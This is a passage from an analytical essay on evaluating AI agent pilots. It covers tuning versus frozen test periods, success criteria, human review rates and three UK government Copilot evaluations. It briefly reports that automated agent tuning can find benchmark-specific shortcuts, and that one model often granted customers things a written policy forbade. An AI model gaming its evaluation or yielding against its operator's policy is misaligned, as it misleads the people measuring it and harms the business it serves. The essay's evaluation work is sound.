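The retail playbook, which Lin and colleagues print in full, tells the agent to correct and retry a failed action, and to pass the customer to a person only if the customer asks. That may have been good advice for the agent whose failures the playbook was based on. In our retailer's offices, it would conflict with the rule that the agent hands over to a person whenever two records disagree.

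A new setting can also increase the number of steps an agent takes without lowering its success rate. One playbook for web research came from an agent that could hold about 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once. With another model and a limit of 128,000, agents using the playbook were no less accurate on the first try, but they made 24.7 tool calls per question instead of 10.4, often repeating the same search. With a new playbook derived in the new setting, tool calls rose to 36.1, with no clear change in accuracy. The test was small, with 100 questions and essentially one playbook, but it suggests that the Cardiff office shouldn't assume that instructions written in Cardiff are safer than those from Leeds. It should test both and count the agent's steps as well as its successes.

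The effect of instructions can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. Vo and colleagues compared a long and a short version of the revenue skill using the same OpenAI model. The short version's pass rate on the test's checks was 12.9 points lower than the long version's in Codex, but 1.2 points higher in Claude Code. Technical errors were more common in Codex, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a firm should retest its instructions before using them in a different harness.

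### Freezing the agent before the test

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by dividing its pilot into a period for tuning and a period for testing.

| Stage | What the team may change | Cases | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, weeks 1–6 | Anything, with an entry in the log | Random requests from the pilot offices, which the team reads closely | Choosing between versions |
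| Test, weeks 7–12 | Nothing, unless a serious fault forces a change | New random requests from the same offices, and from two offices where the team did no tuning | Deciding on the rollout |
| Next version | Anything again | All requests so far, including those from the test | Choosing between versions, until there is a new test |

Throughout both periods, requests should reach the agent in the form they will have after the rollout. Customers' messages should go in unedited. If office supervisors will write the local instructions after the rollout, they should also write them in the pilot, in the time they would normally have, instead of an engineer who has studied the agent for months. The retailer can also change the rollout to match the pilot. If the agent does much better when the request states what outcome the customer wants, the retailer can add a question about that to the chat window,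 as long as the pilot's customers fill in the same form.

The log should record the old and new wording of every change, its date and author, and the cases that prompted it. If the agent does badly in the test, the team can then see which instructions came from a single odd request. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that tune other agents, is a good model. It keeps separate cases for development, validation and the final test, limits the number of trial runs, saves every version, and blocks access to the test cases until tuning is over.

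One advantage of a live pilot over a benchmark is that requests arriving after the freeze are automatically held-out cases, which nobody used to build or adjust the agent. The exceptions are follow-up requests about disputes from the tuning period, which the retailer should report separately. If a serious fault forces a change during the test, the team should make it and restart the count from that day. The test also has to use the full success criterion. The retailer's criterion depends on whether the customer disputes the charge within 60 days, which is too slow for tuning, so the team will probably rely on a clerk's quick judgment in the first six weeks. The resulting agent may satisfy clerks without meeting the full criterion.

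*Bad Genius* (2026) warns that automated tuning can find shortcuts that depend on how a benchmark presents its tasks, and that these shortcuts keep working on held-out tasks presented the same way. In the retailer's pilot, a clerk might label every message, including the held-out ones, "refund" or "dispute" before passing it on. Instructions that rely on these labels would do well throughout the pilot but fail after the rollout, when no clerk adds them. The paper recommends changing the presentation as well as the tasks, which for the retailer means removing the labels during the test. Testing in the two offices where the team did no tuning can similarly reveal instructions that work only with the habits of the pilot offices.

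### Tuning that continues after the rollout

An engineer on the team might object that teams keep improving an agent after the rollout. Vo and colleagues describe business skills as documents that firms revise continually as tools change and staff learn from mistakes. If so, a frozen test measures the agent before months of further improvement, and the retailer might reject an agent that would have been good enough by the summer.

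The objection is partly right. A frozen test measures only one version of the agent, and the team will surely correct some of the faults it reveals. But the retailer can't assume that later tuning will help as much as it seemed to in the pilot. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tuned agents on one set of computer tasks and then introduced a second. One automatic method, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, but its tuning helped little on the new tasks or even did harm. The retailer's engineers will also have less time for each fault once the agent is in 40 offices, and a vendor's model update after the pilot may undo some of their work.

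If the retailer wants to count on gains from future tuning, it can measure how much tuning helps during the pilot. Each Monday it freezes the agent, scores it on a random 300 of that week's requests, and only then lets the team read the failures and change the instructions for the following week. Suppose the weekly success rates are 80%, 83%, 85%, 85% and 86%. Each is a held-out result because the team hadn't tuned that week's version on that week's requests. The rates suggest that tuning added about five points early on and that gains then slowed, although with 300 requests a week, differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The retailer could plan for a success rate of about 85%, but these results wouldn't justify planning for 95%.

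To check whether the later weeks were just easier, the retailer can keep the first week's version running on a small random share of requests. The engineers should also spend no more hours on tuning than they will have for it after the rollout.

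## What counts as success and how much human review it takes

Even with a frozen agent and new requests, the retailer has to decide which outcomes count as correct. The success rate also depends on whether clerks fix mistakes before the customer sees them. With a lenient criterion and careful clerks, the agent that handles 81.5% of the retailer's workload correctly could easily score above 90% with no change to its instructions.

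### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Some of the clearest comparisons between success criteria come from programming, because many projects use both automated tests and human review. A developer or an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none good enough to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

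METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four ready to merge. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. So the agent's success rate was 38% by one criterion and zero by another, and neither figure shows that it may have done much of the work.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger test with better judges. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

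Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which others have long since overtaken, so the gap may be different now.

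The 68% figure also means that experts turned down about a third of the work that a project had actually used, so a firm can't treat every rejection as a failure by the agent. The retailer could copy METR's method by mixing some unlabelled replies from its best clerks into the batch that reviewers judge.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check a particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers checked 27 issues and found only one with a valid change that had failed the tests.

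A different criterion can also change which agent looks best. In the hospital audits by Chatrath and colleagues, systems using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 tied, each giving the right verdict on 75.7% of the development cases. When the researchers also required that the agent make no disqualifying error in its procedure, the rates for the same runs fell to 70.9% for GPT-5.5, 69.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.1% for GLM-5.2.

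### From output to business results

Besides acceptable work on each case, a firm usually wants lower costs, faster service or a better product. These may improve much less than the amount of work people produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise.

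Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests might split their work into smaller ones. The researchers checked for this and found that the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines. Output also rose only slightly on the date of the order. Each developer's output began to rise when that person started using AI, and took about nine months to double. This is fairly good evidence that the developers did more real work.

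It is weaker evidence about the value of that work. Fixes count as output whether they repair old faults or new ones in AI-generated code, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the additional fixes were because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. The developers also worked about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

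The study measured developers' output with AI tools, not the work of an agent alone, but more output doesn't guarantee a business benefit in an agent pilot either. The retailer's agent might double the number of requests each clerk closes while the cost of serving a customer hardly falls, because customers write more often. Individual requests wouldn't show this, so the retailer also has to compare the cost per customer between those assigned to the agent and the rest. It still needs a success criterion for individual cases to reweight results by task class and decide which cases to review.

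*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient measure as the thing that matters, without evidence that the two are correlated. One of its examples is a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients.

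Mondal and Bhardwaj also imagine a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers an AI coding assistant. The vendor reports a high score on programming tests and 32% faster ticket completion. Together with engineers' own reports of their productivity, these results seem enough to justify the purchase. Before choosing measures, Mondal and Bhardwaj would list everyone affected, such as junior engineers, security engineers and the people who use the software, and what each group needs. They haven't tested this procedure on a real purchase, but it is a sensible way to find out what a criterion leaves out.

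Whether a customer stops writing is an unreliable measure of success for the retailer, although software can track it at no cost. A customer who receives a refund that the rules don't allow has no reason to write again, so the pilot would record a success long before the finance department noticed the loss.

The retailer's criterion therefore also requires that the action follow the rules and the reply agree with the records. A person has to check both, but a random sample is enough. Suppose that 88% of customers neither write again within 14 days nor dispute the charge within 60. Specialists check a random 300 of these customers' requests and find that the agent also followed the rules and the records in 278. The estimated success rate is then 0.88 × 278/300, or 81.5%, compared with the 88% the retailer would have reported from the customers' silence alone.

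### Failures caused by the test itself

An agent may fail a case for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that researchers found by reading logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received and did. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks. Installing missing software packages alone improved performance on one cybersecurity test by 10%. A scoring bug in another benchmark led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. When most failures come from a time limit, a slightly faster agent can look far more capable than a slower one.

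The team also examined a well-known test of customer service, in which agents help simulated airline customers while following a written policy. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the answer marked as correct conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The team counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all five tries. By that standard, 13 agents succeeded on an average of 20.8% of all 50 tasks and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones.

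Logs can also reveal problems that a good score doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models by now, scored about the same on the sound tasks. But when the customer pressed for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, a difference that would matter to a retailer whose customers argue about refunds.

AI models can help read the logs, but people still have to check their findings. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to look for faulty tasks in the airline test. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 the researchers had identified by hand, but also flagged 12 they considered sound.

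Whether a pilot should count a technical failure depends on whether its cause will remain after the rollout. For example, an agent might fail 185 of 1,000 requests, 60 of them because the billing system timed out during a nightly backup. If the backup will still run every night after the rollout, customers will have the same trouble, so those 60 failures should count. Excluding those requests would raise the success rate from 81.5% to 86.7% (815/940).

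Even if engineers move the backup, 86.7% may be too high. Timeouts are more likely to interrupt long cases, which tend to be difficult, so the agent might have got many of them wrong anyway. The retailer should fix the fault and test the agent on new requests. Until then, it should report 81.5% with a note about the timeouts.

### How much review adds

Most firms won't let an agent handle everything alone, so a rollout decision depends on how often the agent and its reviewers get cases right together. This depends on three quantities: the agent's own success rate (a), the share of its errors that reach a reviewer (d), and the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes (f). If reviewers never spoil a correct case, then:

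reliability = a + (1 − a) × d × f

For example, an agent might handle 1,000 cases and get 800 right. Staff review 300 of the cases, chosen because they look risky, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%. If the reviewers fix 95% of the errors in those cases, they correct 114, which brings the total to 914 correct cases. The table compares this with two other arrangements that take the same number of reviews.

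| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors fixed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Risky cases, reviewers fix 95% of errors | 300 | 120 | 114 | 91.4% |
| Random cases, reviewers fix 95% of errors | 300 | 60 | 57 | 85.7% |
| Risky cases, busier reviewers fix 70% of errors | 300 | 120 | 84 | 88.4% |

The retailer requires 90%, so only the first arrangement with review passes. A report that stated only "staff reviewed 30% of cases" could describe any of the three.

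Better reviewers can't make up for a poor choice of cases to review. Even if they fixed every error they saw, reliability in the first arrangement would be only 92%, because 80 errors never reach them. For reliability to reach 95%, reviewers would have to see at least three-quarters of the errors.

The 91.4% reliability figure depends on reviewers never making a correct case wrong. This is optimistic, because the maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that their projects had merged. If reviewers wrongly changed 5% of the 180 correct cases they saw, reliability would fall to 90.5%.

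Reviewers could realistically be busier after the rollout, because a pilot involves much less reviewing. The retailer's agent gets one in ten requests during the pilot, so staff who review 30% of its cases review 3% of all requests. If the agent handles every request after the rollout and staff still review 30%, they will have ten times as many cases to review. Unless the retailer assigns more reviewers, each will have less time per case, and the success rate may fall from 91.4% in the pilot to 88.4% in the rollout.

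### Choosing and testing a review policy

Chatrath and colleagues' READY framework uses specifications that can serve as a task scope. It is also a procedure for choosing which cases to review. They demonstrated it with 16 agent systems and 750 hospital audit cases.

The researchers first ran every system on every case without human help, which gave 12,000 runs. For each run, they saved the verdict, whether it was right, and the agent's stated confidence as a percentage. Because a reviewer would see only finished audits, they could use the saved runs to test many review policies.

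Each policy was a confidence threshold. The hospital would accept a verdict if the agent's confidence reached the threshold, and would otherwise send the case to a clinician. For a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), the formula for reliability is:

R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + (1 − c(τ)) × h

Here c(τ) is the share of cases that the hospital accepts without review, a(τ) is the agent's success rate on those, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. For the 1,000 cases, this gives 0.7 × 88.6% + 0.3 × 98% = 91.4%, the same as before. The 98% includes the 180 reviewed cases that the agent had already got right.

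The researchers then split the cases at random into two halves of 375 and used the first half to choose a threshold for each system. If every review takes the same effort, the policy with the least review work is the one that sends the fewest cases to clinicians. The target was 76% reliability, but they chose the policy with the least review work that reached 81% on the first half. The extra five percentage points allow for luck, since the threshold that looks best out of many will usually do a little worse on new cases.

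The researchers froze each threshold and applied it to the second half. A policy qualified only if the lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its estimate was at least 76%. When they repeated the procedure for 31 targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

The system with GLM-5.2 shows why the last step matters. Its policy sent just 10.9% of cases to review and achieved an estimated 76.2%, but the estimate's lower limit was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. Under READY's rules, a firm in this position needs new cases if it wants to adjust the threshold and try again.

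### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, with 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts right. But for the models to qualify at 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A hospital that chose the more accurate model would therefore have needed clinicians to review about a third more cases.

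Sonnet 5's confidence was better than GPT-5.4's at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half; chance is 50%). Across the 16 systems, how well confidence separated right from wrong verdicts had almost no relation to accuracy.

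Less review than these figures show could have worked. A lower threshold for Sonnet 5 would have sent 12.0% of cases to review and still cleared 76% on the second half. But the researchers had no good reason to choose it based on the first half, and choosing it after seeing the second-half results would have turned held-out cases into development cases.

Some agents' confidence scores are too coarse for this kind of policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and no threshold reached 81% on the first half unless clinicians reviewed every case, which would leave the hospital with little reason to use the agent. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. But Qwen required review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. Chatrath and colleagues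 therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

A firm may not need the agent's confidence at all. The researchers tried a policy that always sent a case to review if the agent called the evidence missing or ambiguous, and used confidence only for the rest. They expected this to waste clinicians' time, but on average it sent slightly fewer cases to review (48.9% instead of 53.0%). The agent's verdicts of missing or ambiguous evidence were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain yes or no.

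The retailer could use task classes in a similar way. Billing disputes and complaints make up 30% of its workload but account for 120 of the agent's 185 errors per 1,000 requests. If clerks reviewed every dispute and complaint and fixed 95% of the errors, reliability would rise from 81.5% to 92.9%. This works only if the retailer can recognize these requests before the agent acts on them, and the clerks may well find errors in complaints harder to fix than those in other cases.

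The stricter criterion for the audits, which also counts procedural errors, raised the average share of cases going to review from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the share for two of the Gemini systems rose from about 38% to 100%. A firm therefore can't settle its review policy before its success criterion.

### The reviewers that READY assumes

No clinician reviewed the cases in the READY study. Instead, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to review would be resolved correctly, regardless of which cases were sent. As a result, no policy in the study can exceed 90% reliability, however good the agent is.

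READY's use of a single accuracy figure for reviewers is a strong assumption. In the 1,000-case example, reviewers who fix 95% of errors leave 98% of the risky cases correct but 99% of the random ones, because the random ones contain fewer errors. The busier reviewers leave 88% of the risky cases correct, close to READY's figure. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may vary with the policy, since a policy that works well sends reviewers the hardest cases.

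Lowering the assumed reviewer success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases going to review from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 policies then sent every case to a clinician. Among the frozen policies that qualified, the Sonnet 5 policy would still qualify with a reviewer success rate as low as 67.7%, while the GPT-5.4 policy would need at least 80.5%. The Sonnet 5 policy therefore leaves more room for mistakes by tired or hurried clinicians.

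Real reviewers may not even reach 80%. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a reason not to assume that review helps, though it doesn't show that review makes an agent worse.

Some reviews may not happen at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, although weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These figures don't measure how careful the reviews were.

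READY has other limits. In the hospital audits, the agent finishes its work before a person accepts or replaces it. The retailer's agent writes to customers and issues refunds as it works, so a review at the end may come too late. The retailer would need new runs to test a policy in which clerks step in earlier. A policy qualifies only for the kinds of cases and the agent configuration in the test, and the study doesn't cover how to monitor the agent afterwards.

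### Measuring the reviewers in a pilot

A live pilot can measure what READY had to assume. The retailer could add 100 old cases with known errors, and some known to be correct, to the clerks' review queue, then count how many errors the clerks fix and how many correct answers they wrongly change. The clerks should know that the queue will contain such cases, but not which ones. They should also work at the pace the rollout will require. If that is 80 cases a day per clerk, the retailer can give the whole queue to a few clerks instead of spreading it over every office.

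The retailer also has to check some of the cases that nobody reviewed. If clerks look only at the 300 risky cases, they will find about 120 errors, but they can't tell whether those are 60% of the agent's errors or 95%. A specialist could examine a random sample of 200 from the other 700 cases. If 23 of them are wrong, the retailer can estimate that the review policy leaves about 80 errors in those 700 cases.

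## Three UK government evaluations of the same assistant

In autumn 2024, thousands of British civil servants began trying Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is an assistant rather than an agent. It drafts emails, summarises documents and meetings, and answers questions inside programs such as Word and Outlook, and the user decides what to do with the result. The trials are still useful to anyone planning an agent pilot, because three teams evaluated the same product at about the same time and published figures that look comparable but measure different things.

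The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Two of those organisations also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three results therefore overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate trials.

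| | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who got them | Staff of 12 organisations, roughly in proportion to their workforces | Central office staff who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them | UK-based staff, about 70% volunteers and 30% chosen at random |
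| Tasks | Anything, with extra questions about tasks such as drafting and scheduling | Eight routine tasks | Anything, sorted into 15 types and "other" |
| Outcome | Users' estimate of minutes saved a day | Minutes a day on each task, as reported by staff | Users' estimate of hours saved each time they used Copilot |
| Comparison | None | 2,535 staff without licences | None for the time savings, apart from a few observed tasks |
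| Responses from users | 7,115 | 1,716 | 300 |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | 19 minutes saved a day | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

### Twenty-six minutes, by the users' own estimate

Near the end of its trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands ranging from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. Analysts replaced each band with its midpoint, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and arrived at 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

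To answer this question, users have to compare a real day with an imaginary one in which they did the same work without Copilot. People often get this wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested a different Microsoft product on 181 freelancers, half of whom had the tool. It saved 18 minutes on average at equal accuracy, but 64.5% of its users thought it had saved them more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% more than 30. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 METR trial in which programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. METR (2026) later surveyed people on how much AI adds to the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about such results.

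These findings don't show how much to correct the 26-minute figure, because the tools and tasks were different. But the errors all ran in the same direction, so the figure is more likely too high than too low.

The people who answered the survey were also probably heavier users than those who didn't. About 20% of licence holders didn't use Copilot in any given 30 days, but only 2% of respondents said they hadn't used it at all. The two measures aren't identical, but people who never opened Copilot were probably less likely to answer a survey about it. The 7,115 respondents were 36% of the 20,000 licence holders. If the other 64% saved no time, the average saving across all licence holders falls to about 9 minutes.

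### Nineteen minutes on what?

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its licence holders in February 2025, and then a random sample of staff without licences, matched by grade and business area. Analysts followed a plan they had fixed before collecting the data, and compared the two groups' answers using regression to adjust for measured differences such as age and job. This is the only one of the three evaluations with a large comparison group.

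Its headline figure is easy to misread, though. The estimated daily savings were:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Searching for information or research | 26 |
| Writing an email | 25 |
| Summarising information or research | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking one's own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

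These add up to 155 minutes and average 19. The evaluation says that users saved 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks", which sounds like a daily total but seems to be the average saving per task. The true total is very unlikely to be 155 minutes, because that would be about a third of a working day and only 30% of the department's users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The evaluation describes the outcome as time saved in one place and time spent in another, and it doesn't discuss the total.

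The 19 minutes and the Government Digital Service's 26 are therefore estimates of different things, and the first should not be read as a more careful version of the second. The department also asked its users a question similar to the Government Digital Service's. 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said between 30 minutes and an hour, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. If we take midpoints and count the top band as 60 minutes, as the Government Digital Service did, the average is about 37 minutes. On this measure, which is the closest to like-for-like, the department's users reported saving more time than users across government.

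The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. The unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and several other characteristics moved it only to 11 or 12, and adding interest in AI raised it to 19. The Department for Work and Pensions suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's benefit in estimates that don't adjust for interest. That is possible, but the survey asked users in February how interested they had been when they first heard about the trial, and months with Copilot may have changed how they remembered it. Interest was also by far the largest difference between users and non-users, so the adjustment relies on the minority of users who weren't keen and the minority of non-users who were.

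The interviews give another reason to doubt the savings by task. Few of the 19 users the department interviewed used Copilot for data analysis, and several said it struggled in Excel. Yet the estimated saving on data analysis or coding is 15 minutes a day, averaged over all users. A large saving on a task for which few people used the tool suggests that the two groups differed, or filled in the survey differently, for some reason other than Copilot. A pilot team can check for this by asking about a task the tool can't help with. If users appear to save 15 minutes a day on that too, the other savings are probably inflated by a similar amount.

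The trial excluded frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, whose work is very different from the rest of the department's. But Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* quotes one of the department's work coaches, who advise claimants, as a participant in the cross-government trial. Neither evaluation explains this.

### Counting the work that Copilot created

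The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week, mostly in November 2024. For each use of Copilot, they recorded the time the task took and their guess at how long it would have taken without Copilot. They also recorded whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The analysts then applied this rule:

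- If the person used the output and would have done the task anyway, the saving is the estimated time without Copilot minus the time taken with it.
- Otherwise, the saving is minus the time taken.

Suppose an official spends 20 minutes getting Copilot to make a picture for a newsletter, and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The simple calculation gives a saving of 100 minutes. But if the newsletter would otherwise have had no picture, nobody would have spent those two hours, and under the rule, the 20 minutes count as a loss.

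The table gives the average hours saved per use and the number of uses staff reported. The analysts removed 13 of the 1,424 reports from the time calculations, mostly because of apparent mistakes such as entering minutes as hours, so a few averages are based on one to three fewer reports than the table shows.

| Task | Reports | Hours saved, unadjusted | Adjusted for unused outputs | Adjusted for new tasks too |
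|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Searching for existing information | 57 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 82 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing written materials | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Asking simple questions | 124 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
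| Reviewing code | 17 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Other | 85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails and other messages | 153 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Checking one's own writing | 89 | not given | not given | 0.1 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

If we multiply each average by its number of reports, the adjustment cuts the total time saved from about 1,400 hours to about 600. Spread over 300 diaries and a five-day week, that is a drop from nearly an hour a day to about 25 minutes. These totals are rough because the averages are rounded and the evaluation's chart puts brainstorming at 0.7 hours where its table has 0.5. After the adjustment, the trade department's "small" savings are about the same per respondent as the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes,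 but the Government Digital Service didn't make that adjustment.

For outputs that nobody used, the rule seems right, because the time is lost and the official may still have had to do the task by hand. But it may undervalue new tasks. A summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up could be worth more than the five minutes it took, yet the rule counts it as five minutes lost. An analyst who wanted to stay neutral on the value of new work could count it as zero minutes saved, which would put the savings somewhere between the last two columns. Neither approach corrects a wrong guess about how long a task would have taken by hand.

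The retailer could apply the same rule to its agent. If a clerk spends four minutes checking a proposed billing settlement and then discards it, the pilot's results should count those four minutes as lost time.

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised two reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. Both groups took about the same time over an email. Copilot users were more than four minutes slower at data analysis and less accurate, although the diaries recorded time savings for this task. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without Copilot. The evaluation concludes that these sessions show similar trends to the diaries and that self-reporting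 had only a small effect. This overstates the agreement, since the results for two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries. With two or three people in each group, the sessions were also too small to establish how much self-reporting affected the diaries.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed a difference. But only six such colleagues were interviewed, and the department acknowledges that productivity wasn't one of the evaluation's main aims and that little data was collected on it. So this isn't evidence that Copilot doesn't raise productivity.

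### Did the diaries represent the department?

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, which could have shown what Copilot does for people who hadn't asked for it. Much of that opportunity was lost because 82% of the 300 usable diaries came from volunteers. Volunteers held about 700 licences and randomly chosen staff about 300, so roughly 35% of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the randomly chosen staff.

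The department's test showed that a gap this large was very unlikely to be chance. The department still decided not to reweight the results, because volunteers and randomly chosen staff who returned diaries didn't differ significantly in satisfaction. It concluded that the respondents "could be considered representative of the department", but warned that they might have unknown biases.

One gap in this reasoning is that a test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. This test compared about 246 diaries from volunteers with 54 from randomly chosen staff. If 72% of each group were satisfied, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

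Satisfaction is also a poor measure of time saved. Someone who uses Copilot twice a week to tidy up an email can be as satisfied as someone who drafts reports with it every day. The department's listed tests compare volunteers with randomly chosen staff on satisfaction, willingness to recommend Copilot, hours of training and number of tasks recorded, but not on time saved.

And the test compares only people who replied, so it excludes the four-fifths of randomly chosen staff who returned no usable diary. Some of them may have had nothing to record. In the main week of the diary study, a third of licence holders didn't use Copilot at all.

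Suppose that volunteers save 30 minutes a day and everyone else saves 10 (the figures are invented). With 82% of diaries coming from volunteers, the diaries would average about 26 minutes. If only a fifth of the department's staff would volunteer, the department's real average would be 14. Reweighting the diaries to the 70–30 split of licences wouldn't fix this, because that split reflects how the department gave out licences, not how many of its staff would volunteer. It would have been better to report the randomly chosen staff separately, even with a wide margin of error, and to use any spare effort to chase their missing diaries.

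The pensions department gave out Copilot licences first come, first served, often at a manager's discretion, rather than to randomly chosen users. Its results therefore describe what Copilot does for people who asked for it early or whose colleagues thought of them.

### What the differences in scope explain

The headline figures seem to disagree mostly because they are in different units. One is a daily total, another is apparently an average over eight tasks, and the third is a set of savings per use. The trade department's adjustment explains much of the remaining difference, since without it the diaries would have shown about twice the Government Digital Service's figure.

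Differences in timing and staff could explain why the pensions department's users, when asked directly, gave higher estimates than users across government. They had access to Copilot for up to five months instead of three, had no Christmas break just before the survey, and all worked in central offices, where there is more drafting and searching to do. In their survey, 65% said they used Copilot daily.

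The organisation itself may matter as much as any of this. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of Copilot among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Workers with a licence used it in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest usage, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted usage better than industry or earlier work habits did. An average over 12 government organisations could easily hide differences like these.

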